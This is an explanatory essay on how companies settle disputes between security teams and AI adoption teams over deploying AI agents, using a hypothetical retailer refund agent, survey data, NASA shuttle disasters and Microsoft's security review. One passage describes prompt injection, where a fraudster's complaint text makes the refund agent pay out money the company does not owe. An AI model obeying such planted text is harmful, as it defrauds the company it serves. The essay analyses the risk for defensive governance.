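# Security Teams and AI Adoption Teams: How Companies Settle Disputes over AI Agents

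## The two sides and how a company decides

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, using the permissions of a person or system. Two groups usually have a stake in a company's decision to use one. The adoption team is responsible for getting AI into use. It may be a business unit such as customer service, a central AI group, or a senior executive who sponsors the project. The security team, led by a chief information security officer (CISO), protects the company's systems and data and is accountable when something goes wrong. The CISO works alongside other risk functions, the groups that check other people's decisions for danger, including compliance, legal, and, in banks, a model risk group that tests models before staff rely on them.

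Security and adoption teams often disagree about whether a particular agent should go live, and companies differ in who makes the final decision. It may be the adoption team, or the security team if it holds a veto (the power to stop a deployment without anyone else's consent). Other companies leave the decision to the manager whose business the agent serves, or try to agree on a rule before a dispute arises.

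### What an agent adds to an old quarrel

Security staff were arguing with their colleagues about AI well before agents arrived. Employees pasted customer lists, contracts and source code into public chatbots, often without the employer's approval, and the company lost control of the data. That worry has not gone away. Of the 650 CISOs whose answers fill Splunk's *From Risk to Resilience in the AI Era* (2026), 78% ranked data leaks as their top concern about AI. (Splunk sells security software.)

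But a chatbot only returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent can act without a person making that decision. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, explains that people still set the goals and permissions, but agents "execute goal directed actions over time rather than simply providing advice".

A retailer might want an agent to handle refunds by reading a customer's complaint, looking up the order and sending the money back. The agent needs permission to write to the payment system, and the project only saves money if no clerk has to approve each refund. A fraudster can then write a complaint containing text that the model mistakes for an instruction, an attack called prompt injection, and share the wording with a few thousand others. Filters that scan outgoing messages for card numbers or customer records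 won't help, because the company has paid out money it did not owe without leaking any data.

Such access is already common. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), a survey of security professionals that the vendor Netskope distributes, found that 53% of organisations had agents with write access to collaboration tools, 40% to email, 25% to code repositories and 8% to identity providers, which control who can log in to other systems. It also found that 91% of organisations learned what an agent had done only afterwards.

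On 1 May 2026, six cyber security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). In its announcement, CISA (2026), the American civilian agency among the six, listed privilege escalation (an agent gaining more access than anyone intended) and "accountability gaps" among the new risks. As an example of such a gap, when a clerk wrongly refunds an order, everyone knows whose decision it was, but when the refund agent does it, the blame could fall on whoever wrote its instructions, whoever granted its access, the manager who approved the project or the company that supplied the model.

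The agencies do see a use for agents in tasks that are repetitive, well defined and low in risk. Refunds are repetitive, and the retailer can define them fairly well, but the two sides will argue about whether they are low in risk.

### What each side answers for

The adoption team is responsible for results, and the pressure on it starts with senior executives. Writer, which sells an AI agent platform, surveyed 1,200 of them in the winter of 2025–26. Among the chief executives, 64% feared losing their jobs if they failed to lead their company through the change to AI, and 60% of all the executives planned to lay off employees who can't or won't use it. A head of customer service in such a company knows that a stalled refund agent would look bad in an annual review.

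CISOs answer for security incidents, and many worry about being held personally liable. In Splunk's survey, which Oxford Economics ran in July and August 2025, 78% of CISOs had this worry, up from 56% a year earlier. The survey also found that 96% were now responsible for AI governance and risk management. Splunk also describes boards mandating AI across the business, so a CISO may have to help the company adopt AI and still take the blame if it goes badly.

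This description somewhat oversimplifies both sides. Deloitte, the consulting firm, surveyed 662 senior technology leaders at large organisations and reports that companies judge many CISOs not only on breaches but also on measures such as how well they build security into AI projects and how much business value they make possible by reducing risk. Tying pay to such measures should soften the conflict. But the same survey also gives reason to expect conflict, since only 11% of the technology leaders counted legal, compliance and risk staff as critical to reaching their own objectives.

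### The three lines

Many companies, especially banks, use a model called the "three lines" to describe who does what in managing risk. Britain's financial regulator noted in 2003 that many firms already worked this way, according to Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), and the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks worldwide, adopted the model in 2015. The best-known version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, which published its first version in 2013 and the current one in July 2026, in its *Statements of Position*.

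The first line is management, which runs the business and therefore manages its risks. For the refund agent, that means the head of customer service. The second line gives management expertise and support, monitors what it does and challenges it. This line includes compliance and, on most readings, the CISO. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board. An auditor might test a year later whether the agreed refund limits were really in force. Auditors do not settle the original dispute, though. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) summarises the IIA's updated statement as saying that they may not take on decision-making authority.

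On paper, then, the head of customer service decides. In its 2020 version, the IIA explicitly leaves responsibility for managing risk with the first line, even in regulated banks where the law gives the risk function its own reporting line to the board. The second line can "challenge" a decision but not veto it. A CISO who loses the argument can escalate it, ultimately to the board, which sets how much risk the company will tolerate.

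In practice, companies commonly push ownership of a risk up to the second line, contrary to the model, because of internal politics, according to IANS's *How to Apply the Three Lines of Defense* (2022). Security also doesn't fit neatly into one line. Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, points out that information security staff design and run controls, which is first-line work, but also advise and challenge everybody else. This overlap matters more for agents than it did for chatbots, because a security team that runs the system issuing the refund agent's credentials can stop the agent by withholding them, whoever formally has the authority to decide. Marks also asks whether the model changes any decision a board or senior manager makes.

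A committee usually fills the gap. Splunk found CISOs sitting on cross-functional groups that vet proposed uses of AI, and Deloitte found decision rights spread over business units, technology leaders and governance councils. Deloitte advises naming a business owner, a technical owner and a risk oversight owner for each significant use, and writing down who may approve it and who may pause it. If the committee can't agree, a named manager may still sign a risk acceptance, a recorded decision to go ahead despite a known risk. Ideally the board has set a limit for that manager to work within, but often there isn't one. The security chief of a large Japanese financial group told Deloitte that in many organisations "no one has really clearly defined what the cyber risk appetite should be".

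### The refund agent in numbers

The figures in this example are invented, but the trade-off is realistic. The retailer's agent saves $2m a year in staff time, but fraud or a faulty rule applied to a great many orders could cost the company $40m in a single incident. If *p* is the chance of that happening in a given year, the agent is worth $2m − *p* × $40m a year.

| Yearly chance of the $40m loss | Expected loss per year | Value of the agent per year |
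|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.8m | +$1.2m |
| 5% | $2.0m | 0 |
| 6% | $2.4m | −$0.4m |

The break-even chance is the saving divided by the loss, here 2/40, or 5%. So two people can agree on the saving, the loss and the method and still reach opposite decisions, because one puts the chance of the loss at 2% and the other at 6%.

Experience will not settle the disagreement soon enough to be useful. If the company starts out evenly split between the two estimates and then runs the agent for a year without a disaster, the odds move only to about 51 to 49 in the optimists' favour, because a clean year was 98% likely if the optimists are right and 94% likely if the pessimists are. After ten clean years the odds reach only about 60 to 40, and by then the company will have replaced the model many times. Pooling experience across companies would help, but companies often don't share it. In a survey by HiddenLayer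 (2026), a firm that sells security for AI systems, 53% of respondents admitted they had withheld reports of AI breaches for fear of a backlash, and 31% of organisations did not know whether they had suffered one in the past year.

The $2m saving is also a guess, because the retailer would not save that much if it had to switch the agent off after four months. In a poll of more than 2,500 leaders by Sinch, a communications company, 74% had shut down or rolled back an AI agent in customer service, according to ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service*.

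Nobody can check the estimated chance of a disaster, so incentives have a lot of influence on it. If the company approves the agent and the $40m loss arrives, the inquiry will start with the security review, which has the CISO's name on it. But if the company refuses an agent that would have run for twenty years without trouble, nobody ever finds out. The head of customer service misses a savings target, and the CISO's record stays clean. So even a CISO who privately puts the chance at 4% a year, which would make the agent worth $0.4m a year to the company, has a personal reason to say no. The sponsor is biased towards approval, because even at 6% a year the chance of getting through three years without a disaster is 83%, and many sponsors will have changed jobs by then. Each can sincerely believe the figure that suits them, because there is so little evidence to contradict it.

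This calculation counts one $40m loss as exactly as bad as twenty missed savings of $2m. That is wrong for any company that $40m would cripple, and such a company should want the chance of that loss to be well below 5%. But the company may be able to limit the loss. If a hard cap on refunds held the worst case to $10m, the break-even chance would rise to 20%, and the optimist and the pessimist could both say yes without changing their estimates.

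### How common the dispute is

Three vendors have published figures on this: TrendAI in *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026), HiddenLayer in its 2026 survey, and Writer in the 2025 and 2026 editions of its *AI Adoption Study*.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendAI, 2026 | 3,700 business and IT decision-makers in 23 countries | Have felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns | 67% | Security software |
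| HiddenLayer, 2026 | 250 IT and security leaders | Internal conflict over ownership of AI security controls | 73% | Security for AI systems |
| Writer, 2025 | 800 US executives | Tension between IT teams and other lines of business | 68% | An AI platform for companies |
| Writer, 2026 | 1,200 executives in the US and Europe | AI has created tension between IT and other lines of business | 78% | An AI agent platform |

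The last column matters because most surveys about AI risk and conflict at work come from firms that sell a remedy for whatever they measure. The numbers may still be accurate, but the sponsor picks the question, the respondents and the headline, and the wording tends to get stronger as a finding is repeated. In Writer's press release, 35% of executives "aren't very confident" that they could pull the plug on a rogue agent. In *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), a page on Writer's own site, the same 35% "admit they couldn't immediately" do it, which is a stronger claim.

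TrendAI's 67% is the figure closest to the refund agent case, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. According to a fuller paraphrase of the question in Lagonsin (2026), *Australian boards pressured to rush AI despite risks*, business decision-makers had felt pressure to approve AI initiatives that posed *potential* security or compliance risks. Nearly every AI project poses a potential risk, and most managers have felt pressure to approve something. The one in seven who called their concerns "extreme" are more telling. In TrendAI's American release, those concerns were "overridden", with no indication of who overrode them, but in TrendAI's text as carried by the CIO network CIONET, the respondents were "overriding them" themselves. These respondents may have objected and been overruled, or they may have weighed a risk and gone ahead, which is what the three lines ask managers to do.

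HiddenLayer measured a slightly different kind of dispute, over who owns the controls. Two teams can fight over that because both want the job or because neither does, and they may still agree completely about whether to launch. HiddenLayer's figure the year before was 76%, but it measured "ongoing internal debate" about which teams should control AI security, so the two figures can't show whether conflict is rising or falling. The sample size is also unclear, because the release gives 250 leaders, while HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), the report's web page, gives more than 500 professionals.

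Writer asked most directly about the two sides but seems to have surveyed only one. The respondent profile in its *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026) lists human resources, finance, customer service, legal, marketing and sales, at 17% each, but not IT or security. The ten-point rise between editions is also hard to interpret, because the 2025 sample was entirely American and the 2026 one added several European countries. In both years Writer surveyed only executives whose companies permit generative AI, which excluded companies where the risk side had won outright.

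## The case for moving first

People who want to deploy agents quickly start with the cost of delay. By the optimist's estimate, the refund agent is worth $1.2m a year, so each month in review costs the retailer $100,000. No incident report records that loss, so nobody has to explain it to the board.

Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, made the best-known statement of this case in a memo to staff, which he published in April 2025 because it was already leaking. He called stagnation "slow-motion failure" and compared the company to the Red Queen's race in *Alice*, where the runners must keep running to stay in place. In a company that grows 20–40% a year, he wrote, people must improve at least that fast to keep their position.

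Lütke also argued that people learn to use AI well only by using it a lot. If he is right, a late starter can't buy the experience an early one has gained. A retailer that launches a refund agent this year will know by next year which complaints confuse the agent, and a rival that waited won't, even if it buys the same model. But some of this knowledge will become outdated each time the retailer changes models, and the rival can learn from the retailer's public mistakes.

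Supporters also point out that attackers don't wait for approval to use AI. In Darktrace's *THE State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a survey by a security vendor, 87% of security leaders said AI was significantly increasing the number of threats they faced, and 96% said defensive AI significantly improved their capabilities. That is a good reason for the security team to adopt AI quickly for its own work. It is a weak reason to deploy the refund agent quickly, because that agent does no security work and gives attackers another target. In the same survey, 92% worried about the security implications of agents across their workforce.

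### Mandates

Lütke turned his argument into rules. Shopify teams that want more staff must first show why AI can't do the work, performance and peer reviews include questions about AI use, and executives have to comply too. A head of customer service who wants ten more clerks must explain why an agent couldn't do their work, so a security team's refusal to approve an agent becomes part of the argument over headcount.

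Meta followed in November 2025. Its head of people, Janelle Gale, told employees that reviews from 2026 would cover their "AI-driven impact" and that the company wanted to recognise those "helping us get there faster" (HR Grapevine, *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026*, 2025). In January, Meta rebuilt its review system to offer the highest performers bonuses of more than 200% (Munis, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, 2026).

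The consultancy Accenture requires staff who want a promotion to use its AI tools. Julie Sweet, its chief executive, argues that nobody would call it coercion to require someone to use a computer. She also says Accenture spent three years getting people used to the tools first (Rogelberg, 2026, *If you want to get promoted, you’ve got to do the things*). Accenture exempts staff in 12 European countries and those working on US federal contracts (Fortune, 2026). KPMG, a rival, rates its staff on how well they met the firm's AI objectives, according to Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Staff to Be Rated on AI Usage in Yearly Performance Reviews*.

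It is hard to tell how common such rules are. IT Brew's *Most companies are requiring employees to use AI* (2026) cites a survey of 1,295 companies in which 58% required some employees to use AI. That figure is probably too high for companies in general. Rogelberg cites a Gallup poll in which only 38% of companies had brought AI into their work by the end of 2025, and companies that haven't adopted AI are unlikely to require it.

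### Two-way doors

To decide which risks a company can take quickly, supporters use a distinction from Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder. In his 2015 letter to shareholders, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016), he described some decisions as one-way doors, "consequential and irreversible or nearly irreversible", which a company should make slowly and after wide consultation. Most decisions are two-way doors, and people can reverse them if they turn out badly. Bezos complained that large companies put both kinds through the same slow process and become less inventive as a result.

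He went further a year later in Amazon's *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, recommending that companies make most decisions with about 70% of the information they would like to have. He wrote that waiting for 90% usually means being slow. A company that corrects its mistakes well may find being wrong less harmful than it expected, he argued, "whereas being slow is going to be expensive for sure".

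His successor, Andy Jassy, told Amazon shareholders that people can make two-way decisions "quickly and locally". "Locally" matters more in a dispute over an agent, because it means that if the launch is a two-way door, the team closest to the work decides and the security team advises.

Bezos also wanted teams with conflicting objectives to escalate their disagreements at once, since otherwise "whoever has more stamina carries the decision". A review committee can stop an adoption team's project this way without ever refusing it, by holding more meetings until the project's sponsor gives up.

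Most leaders in the Sinch poll had shut down or rolled back a customer-service agent. This suggests that launching one doesn't commit a company for long, though a sceptic will also read it as proof that the agents were no good.

### What agents have delivered

Jassy wrote in his 2026 letter to Amazon shareholders that six engineers working with Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, took 76 days to rebuild the engine that runs AI models for customers of its Bedrock service. He estimated that the job would normally take about 40 people a year. At face value, that is about 1.2 person-years of work instead of 40. But the 40 is an estimate by a company that sells Kiro, and nobody built the engine the old way for comparison. Jassy also described the six as very skilled and excited about starting over, and such a team might have beaten the estimate without an agent.

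According to Munis, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, similarly claimed that his best engineer spends the equivalent of a salary on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, and is five to ten times as productive. Meta would then be paying about double for at least five times the output, which Bosworth called "easy money". But the claim covers only his best engineer, and Munis doesn't explain how Bosworth measured the productivity.

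Meta then planned to shrink many teams by 60%, assuming that such gains from AI would let the smaller teams work as well as before, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. In May 2026 it laid off 10% of its employees but called off planning for a second round in November. Gizmodo's *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing* attributes the retreat to bugs in the software that was to take over the work, while *The Pulse* describes employees in open revolt. Meta had more reason to believe in the gains than most companies, and more AI to use in pursuing them, but it still wasn't ready to rely on them.

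Broader evidence points to small effects so far. In a US National Bureau of Economic Research study of 6,000 senior executives, published in February 2026, about 90% reported that AI had made no difference to employment or productivity over the previous three years, according to Rogelberg. They expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. Supporters of speed can fairly attribute the lack of past effects to limited use. Two-thirds of the executives used AI, but for only about 1.5 hours a week, which is too little to change much, and for most of those three years companies were buying chatbots rather than agents.

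Some of the disappointment does concern agents. George Sivulka, whose company Hebbia sells AI to large financial firms, argues that businesses that rushed into mass use of agents ended up with software that costs more than people (Fortune, 2026). In Ponemon Institute's *Managing Risks and Optimizing the Value of AI, GenAI & Agentic AI* (2026), 44% of IT and security staff rated agents highly effective at automating their security teams' manual tasks. These ratings are opinions, and the 44% excludes anyone who rated agents 6 out of 10.

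The large gains all come from unusually good software engineers who can tell when an agent has gone wrong. Evidence from Bedrock is therefore a weak guide to what a retailer would gain from an agent that issues refunds without a clerk checking them.

### How long review takes

Estimating the cost of delay requires knowing how long security review holds agents back. Three surveys from early 2026 cover related questions, but none measures this.

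Apono, which sells tools for controlling access to company systems, commissioned a survey of 250 senior security professionals in December 2025. *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that for 98% of them, security and data concerns had already slowed agent projects, added review steps or narrowed the projects' scope. Moderate slowdowns or extra scrutiny were reported by 77%, and significant delays or reduced scope by 21%. These categories are broad, and the second would include both a refund agent that launched on time with a $50 limit and one that spent a year in committee review. Nobody reported how many months the delays lasted, and Apono didn't survey the projects' sponsors.

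Okta's *Survey* (2026) has a smaller sample. The research firm AlphaSights questioned 150 IT and security decision-makers in January 2026, and 69% reported that security concerns were slowing their adoption of agents. Such concerns can slow adoption without a security review, since a head of customer service may hesitate without any push from the CISO. Okta sells identity software and used the results to promote its own protocol for controlling agents' access.

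The Ponemon Institute's survey, which the software company OpenText paid for, is much larger, with 1,878 respondents, although they were only 3.3% of the people Ponemon approached. Its most quoted figure is that 43% named a lack of proper risk and security controls as a reason not to adopt agents. Ponemon uses this to explain why 19% of organisations have no plans to adopt them. If only those organisations answered the question, the 43% is about 8% of the whole sample. Security Management's *From Data Theft to Security Control Doubts* reported the figure under a heading about risk concerns "delaying deployment", although organisations with no plans to adopt agents are not delaying a deployment. The survey also found that 28% gave unclear business value as a reason.

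Security worries clearly affect many agent projects, but the length of the delay remains a guess. On the optimist's figures, a three-month delay would cost the retailer $0.3m once. If the review leads to a fix that cuts the yearly chance of disaster from 2% to 1%, it saves $0.4m for each year the agent runs, which covers the cost of the delay after nine months. If the review doesn't change the agent, the $0.3m is wasted.

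### Objections and replies

Bezos illustrated his advice to "disagree and commit" with an Amazon Studios production that he had doubts about but approved anyway. Had it flopped, Amazon would have lost its own money. With AI agents, the person who takes the risk often doesn't bear the loss. The CISO may take the blame for a launch that somebody else wanted, and customers can lose money if an agent wrongly denies them refunds. Charging losses to the sponsor's budget, as supporters may suggest, would work for regular $50 frauds but not for a $40m loss, which no customer-service budget could absorb.

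Reversibility is a harder problem because many of an agent's actions can't be undone, even though the decision to launch it can. The retailer can switch off the refund agent in a minute, but it can't easily recover money from a few thousand fraudsters. Leaked data can't easily be recovered either, and 83% of Okta's respondents named it as a concern. Agents also make mistakes faster than people. Avner (2026), writing for Apono in *Agentic AI Risk Survey*, argues that an overprivileged agent can do the same damage as an overprivileged person, only faster and on a larger scale.

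The best reply to this objection is to change what the agent can do so that its mistakes are easy to undo. It could issue store credit, which the retailer can cancel, or hold each payment for 48 hours. Bezos's distinction still holds, but applying it takes more work because the team has to ask whether it can undo each of the agent's actions, instead of whether it can cancel the project.

The argument from learning is also limited here, because a few months of live running will show whether the $2m saving is real but will reveal almost nothing about the chance of a disaster.

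Usage targets have the worst record. They reward employees for launching agents without asking whether they should. Meta employees competed on a token-use leaderboard built by a colleague, and some left agents running for hours to climb it. The top user averaged 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which Munis estimates could have cost Meta more than $1.4m. Engineers at Microsoft and Salesforce also used tokens just to hit usage metrics, according to Gergely in *The Pulse*.

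In April 2025, the language-learning company Duolingo announced that it would assess employees on their AI use, but it dropped the idea within a year. *‘I’m not going to force you’* (Munis, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, came to feel that the company was pushing something that "in some cases did not fit". In September 2026, Meta told its engineers that it "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact". Meta says this clarifies what it had always done, though some employees disagree, according to *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (Cornelißen, 2026).

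A supporter of mandates could answer that Meta's had already achieved its purpose by then. The same memo put the share of code changes made with an agent's help at 93%, according to 龙's Chinese-language report, *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*. How much of that the mandate caused is unknown, since engineers at companies without one were also adopting coding agents. A better reply is to reward results. Omnisend, a marketing software company, offers raises of 2–4% to outstanding AI users and judges them partly on the time and money their AI use saves. Bezos would presumably approve, since he also warns managers, in the letter urging speed, against mistaking a proxy for the result they want.

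### Deciding on the refund agent

Someone who holds this view would let the head of customer service launch the agent this month, on a small scale. It might handle 5% of complaints and pay no more than $50 on any one of them and $10,000 a day in total (these figures are also invented). The payment system would enforce both limits, so no wording in a complaint could make the agent exceed them. If fraudsters took the full amount every day for a month before anyone noticed, the retailer would lose about $300,000.

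The security team would check that the limits work and could escalate an objection within days, but it could not delay the launch. After a month, the head of customer service would compare the agent's refunds with what clerks would have paid, then either raise the limits or switch the agent off.

As the agent's limits rise, a single bad week could eventually cost tens of millions. By Bezos's own test, the next increase is then a one-way door that deserves a slow decision. But the head of customer service, who has a savings target to meet, decides when the agent has reached that point.

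## The case for a veto

Supporters of a veto argue that advice works only until it conflicts with a promised launch date. The person who promised the date then decides how much weight to give the advice. A head of customer service with a savings target is in that position, so someone who doesn't report to them has to be able to stop the launch. NASA and Microsoft both came to this view after failures of their own.

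### Challenger

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that Challenger would launch the next morning, when the temperature was forecast to be 26°F. They worried about the O-rings, rubber seals that keep hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints. Cold rubber is stiff and seals slowly. On the coldest earlier launch, with the seals at 53°F, more soot had blown past them than on any other flight.

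The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident reconstructed the evening from testimony. On a conference call that began at 8:45 p.m., Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, objected that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule the night before a launch, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. Thiokol's engineers couldn't prove him wrong. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had seen jet-black grease between the seals after the cold launch, but soot had also got past a seal at 75°F. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he couldn't, because he had no data.

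Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague argued their case again, with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw that they weren't getting through. The most senior manager then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, although no engineer had spoken in favour of launching, and at about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launch. Its representative at the launch site, Allan McDonald, kept objecting until he was told that this was not his concern and that NASA would pass on his views "in advisory capacity". Later that night Mulloy spoke to the manager of the whole shuttle programme about the recovery ships, but did not mention the seals. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff and its crew of seven died.

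Thiokol had something close to a veto that night, since Hardy had said he would not launch over its objection, but it lacked independence. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer". A company that gives its security team a veto but lets the adoption team control the security team's budget would repeat that arrangement.

The burden of proof had also moved. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly, but that on this evening he found himself trying to prove that they would fail. In the dispute over the refund agent, whichever side has to prove its case will lose, because nobody can prove whether the yearly chance of a $40m loss is 2% or 6%.

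A strict rule about escalation might have saved Challenger without a veto. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials in charge would have launched had they known all the facts, and the launch director testified that he would have stopped the launch. But the rule would have depended on Mulloy recognising that the dispute was serious enough to pass upwards, and he told the Commission that he still regarded it as a matter for his own level.

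### Columbia

The Commission recommended a safety office with direct authority across NASA, independent of the programmes it checked. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA created a headquarters safety office in July 1986 but didn't give it that authority, and the programmes still funded safety staff at the space centres. On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch.

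Engineers had asked for pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove the danger without the pictures that could have shown it. Safety staff attended the relevant meetings but were "largely silent". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed the way NASA had organised its safety staff. Programmes bought safety services from the centres, so the experts' jobs depended on the people they were checking. One official at the Johnson Space Center advised the shuttle programme on safety and also ran the review that was supposed to check that advice for headquarters. NASA had told the investigators that any employee could stop work at the first hint of a problem, but they found this was not true in practice.

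The programme could also waive its own rules. Its list of critical items included 4,222 whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and the programme had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, as the journalist Graham Warwick reported.

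In 2002, a task force suggested that an independent safety group hold one of three "keys" to each launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called this idea imperfect. It agreed that an independent group should be able to stop a launch, but it also wanted an independent technical authority to write the standards, grant every waiver and decide what counted as an anomaly. Headquarters would pay for this authority, which would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. A group that owns the standards can object while changes are still easy to make, instead of having to choose at the end between delaying a project and letting it proceed.

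The investigators pointed to organisations that already worked this way. The US Navy's reactor programme, which keeps technical authority separate from programme management, had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, which independently verifies Air Force launches, had helped hold their failure rate to 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the investigators chose organisations known for their success, and the Air Force and commercial operators may have differed in many ways other than who verified their rockets.

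### Microsoft's release gate

Microsoft's reason was a run of attacks, including worms that spread through its server software in 2001. On 15 January 2002 its chairman, Bill Gates, told all employees in a memo to choose security whenever it conflicted with new features. Microsoft then halted new Windows development for weeks while its developers took security training and searched existing code for flaws. It called these campaigns security pushes. Lipner and Howard (2005), two members of its security staff, concede in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* that the pushes significantly affected plans and schedules and would have been much harder without active support from top management.

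Gates couldn't halt Windows development every year, so Microsoft made security work routine through the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). The SDL has been mandatory since 2004, according to Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A central security team gives each project an adviser, originally called a "security buddy", at the planning stage. The adviser helps the developers work out how someone might attack the product and tells them what they will have to show before release. Near the end of the project, the central team carries out a Final Security Review.

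Microsoft's *Phase 5*, part of its 2012 guidance for other companies, describes the review, though Microsoft's own teams may not follow it exactly. The review takes between a few days and six weeks and should start four to six weeks before release. Before the review, the project team grades each known flaw against a "bug bar", a written set of severity criteria. A product can't pass with any known flaw graded critical, important, moderate or low. Online services also need a security score of B or better.

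Such a rule tempts a team facing a deadline to decide that a flaw isn't a security flaw. According to Lipner and Howard, the reviewers therefore recheck bugs that the team first labelled as security problems and later as harmless.

A team that can't meet a requirement may ask its adviser for an exception, preferably long before the review. The adviser grants it if the overall risk is tolerable, and the team must then fix the problem in the next release. If they can't agree, the adviser can't approve the product and the team can't release it. They then write a joint report describing the risk and the business reason for taking it. The report normally goes to the head of the business unit and the executive responsible for security. A team that falsely claims to have passed fails immediately, and the project's executives and the security executive learn of it.

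Microsoft's more recent *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance* recommends giving every exception an expiry date and a plan for compliance. NASA's shuttle waivers, by contrast, could go unread for a decade.

So the adviser can stop a release, but executives can let it go ahead. This is not a full veto, but the side that wants to launch has to act, because the product stays unreleased if nobody does anything.

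The early results were good. In the two years after Microsoft released Windows Server 2003, the first version of Windows to go through most of the process, it issued one security bulletin for the included web server. Lipner and Howard themselves thought it premature to claim that the process worked, because the samples were small. Microsoft was also comparing new products with its own older ones, so the effect of the review is hard to separate from that of better tools and training. Microsoft's serious security failures two decades later show at least that a company has to maintain such a review.

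### Counting the mistakes

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz gave the argument a mathematical form in 1986. They compared a hierarchy, in which a project needs approval at every level, with a polyarchy, in which any one of several people can approve it. A company whose adoption team can take a rejected agent to a friendlier committee is a polyarchy. In their model, the hierarchy rejects more good projects and the polyarchy accepts more bad ones.

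Suppose two reviewers judge projects independently, and each approves 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. If both must approve, 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of good projects pass and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of bad ones. If one approval is enough, a project fails only when both reject it, so 99% of good projects pass and 51% of bad ones. The table applies these two rules and two others to 80 good projects and 20 bad ones. Under the third rule, the adoption team decides alone. Under the fourth, a third reviewer, equally accurate and independent, settles any disagreement.

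| Rule | Good projects approved (of 80) | Bad projects approved (of 20) | Reviews carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must agree (veto) | 64.8 | 1.8 | 178 |
| A third reviewer settles disagreements | 77.8 | 4.3 | 223 |
| Adoption team alone | 72.0 | 6.0 | 100 |
| Either is enough | 79.2 | 10.2 | 122 |

Compared with letting either reviewer approve a project, the veto loses 14.4 more good projects and stops 8.4 more bad ones. It is therefore worthwhile if a bad project costs more than 14.4/8.4, or about 1.7, times what a good one earns. This break-even ratio is the same compared with letting the adoption team decide alone, because both numbers are halved. If only 5 projects in 100 were bad, the ratio would rise to about 8.

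Allowing an appeal to a third reviewer lets through 13 more good projects than the veto and only 2.5 more bad ones, so an absolute veto is better only when a bad project costs more than about five times what a good one earns. Microsoft's escalation path works like this as long as the executive who hears the appeal judges as well as the reviewers do and isn't chasing the same deadline as the product team. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), the economists' later paper, covers such intermediate arrangements, including how much agreement to require from a committee and how much reviewing is worth paying for.

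The refund agent can fall on either side of these thresholds. If a "bad" agent is one with a 6% yearly chance of disaster, it loses $0.4m a year on average, while a good one earns $1.2m. The ratio of loss to gain is a third, and the veto costs more than it saves. But if a bad agent has a security hole that fraudsters are nearly certain to find within the year, it loses about $38m, and the ratio is over 30. The case for a veto is therefore much stronger when security teams find holes than when they are only more pessimistic about the chance of disaster.

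These figures hold only if the two reviewers make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that 4 of the 20 bad projects have a fault that neither reviewer knows how to look for, while each still passes 30% of the bad projects overall. Requiring both to approve then lets through 4.25 bad projects instead of 1.8. The veto still blocks as many good projects as before, so the break-even ratio rises from 1.7 to 4.1. If both reviewers always made the same decision, adding the second would change nothing.

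The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff in the shuttle programme couldn't do detailed analyses of their own, so they either approved the programme's work or argued against people who had more information. A security team is in a similar position if it reads the adoption team's test results on the refund agent but runs no tests itself, because it will miss whatever those tests missed.

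### Objections and replies

Critics of vetoes expect the people who hold them to refuse too much. Data on this are scarce because nobody investigates a refusal, but the model can illustrate the possible losses. Suppose that a nervous security team approves 60% of good projects instead of 90%, and 15% of bad ones instead of 30%. If the adoption team judges projects as before, the extra caution blocks 21.6 more good projects and 0.9 more bad ones. It is worthwhile only if a bad project costs more than 24 times what a good one earns.

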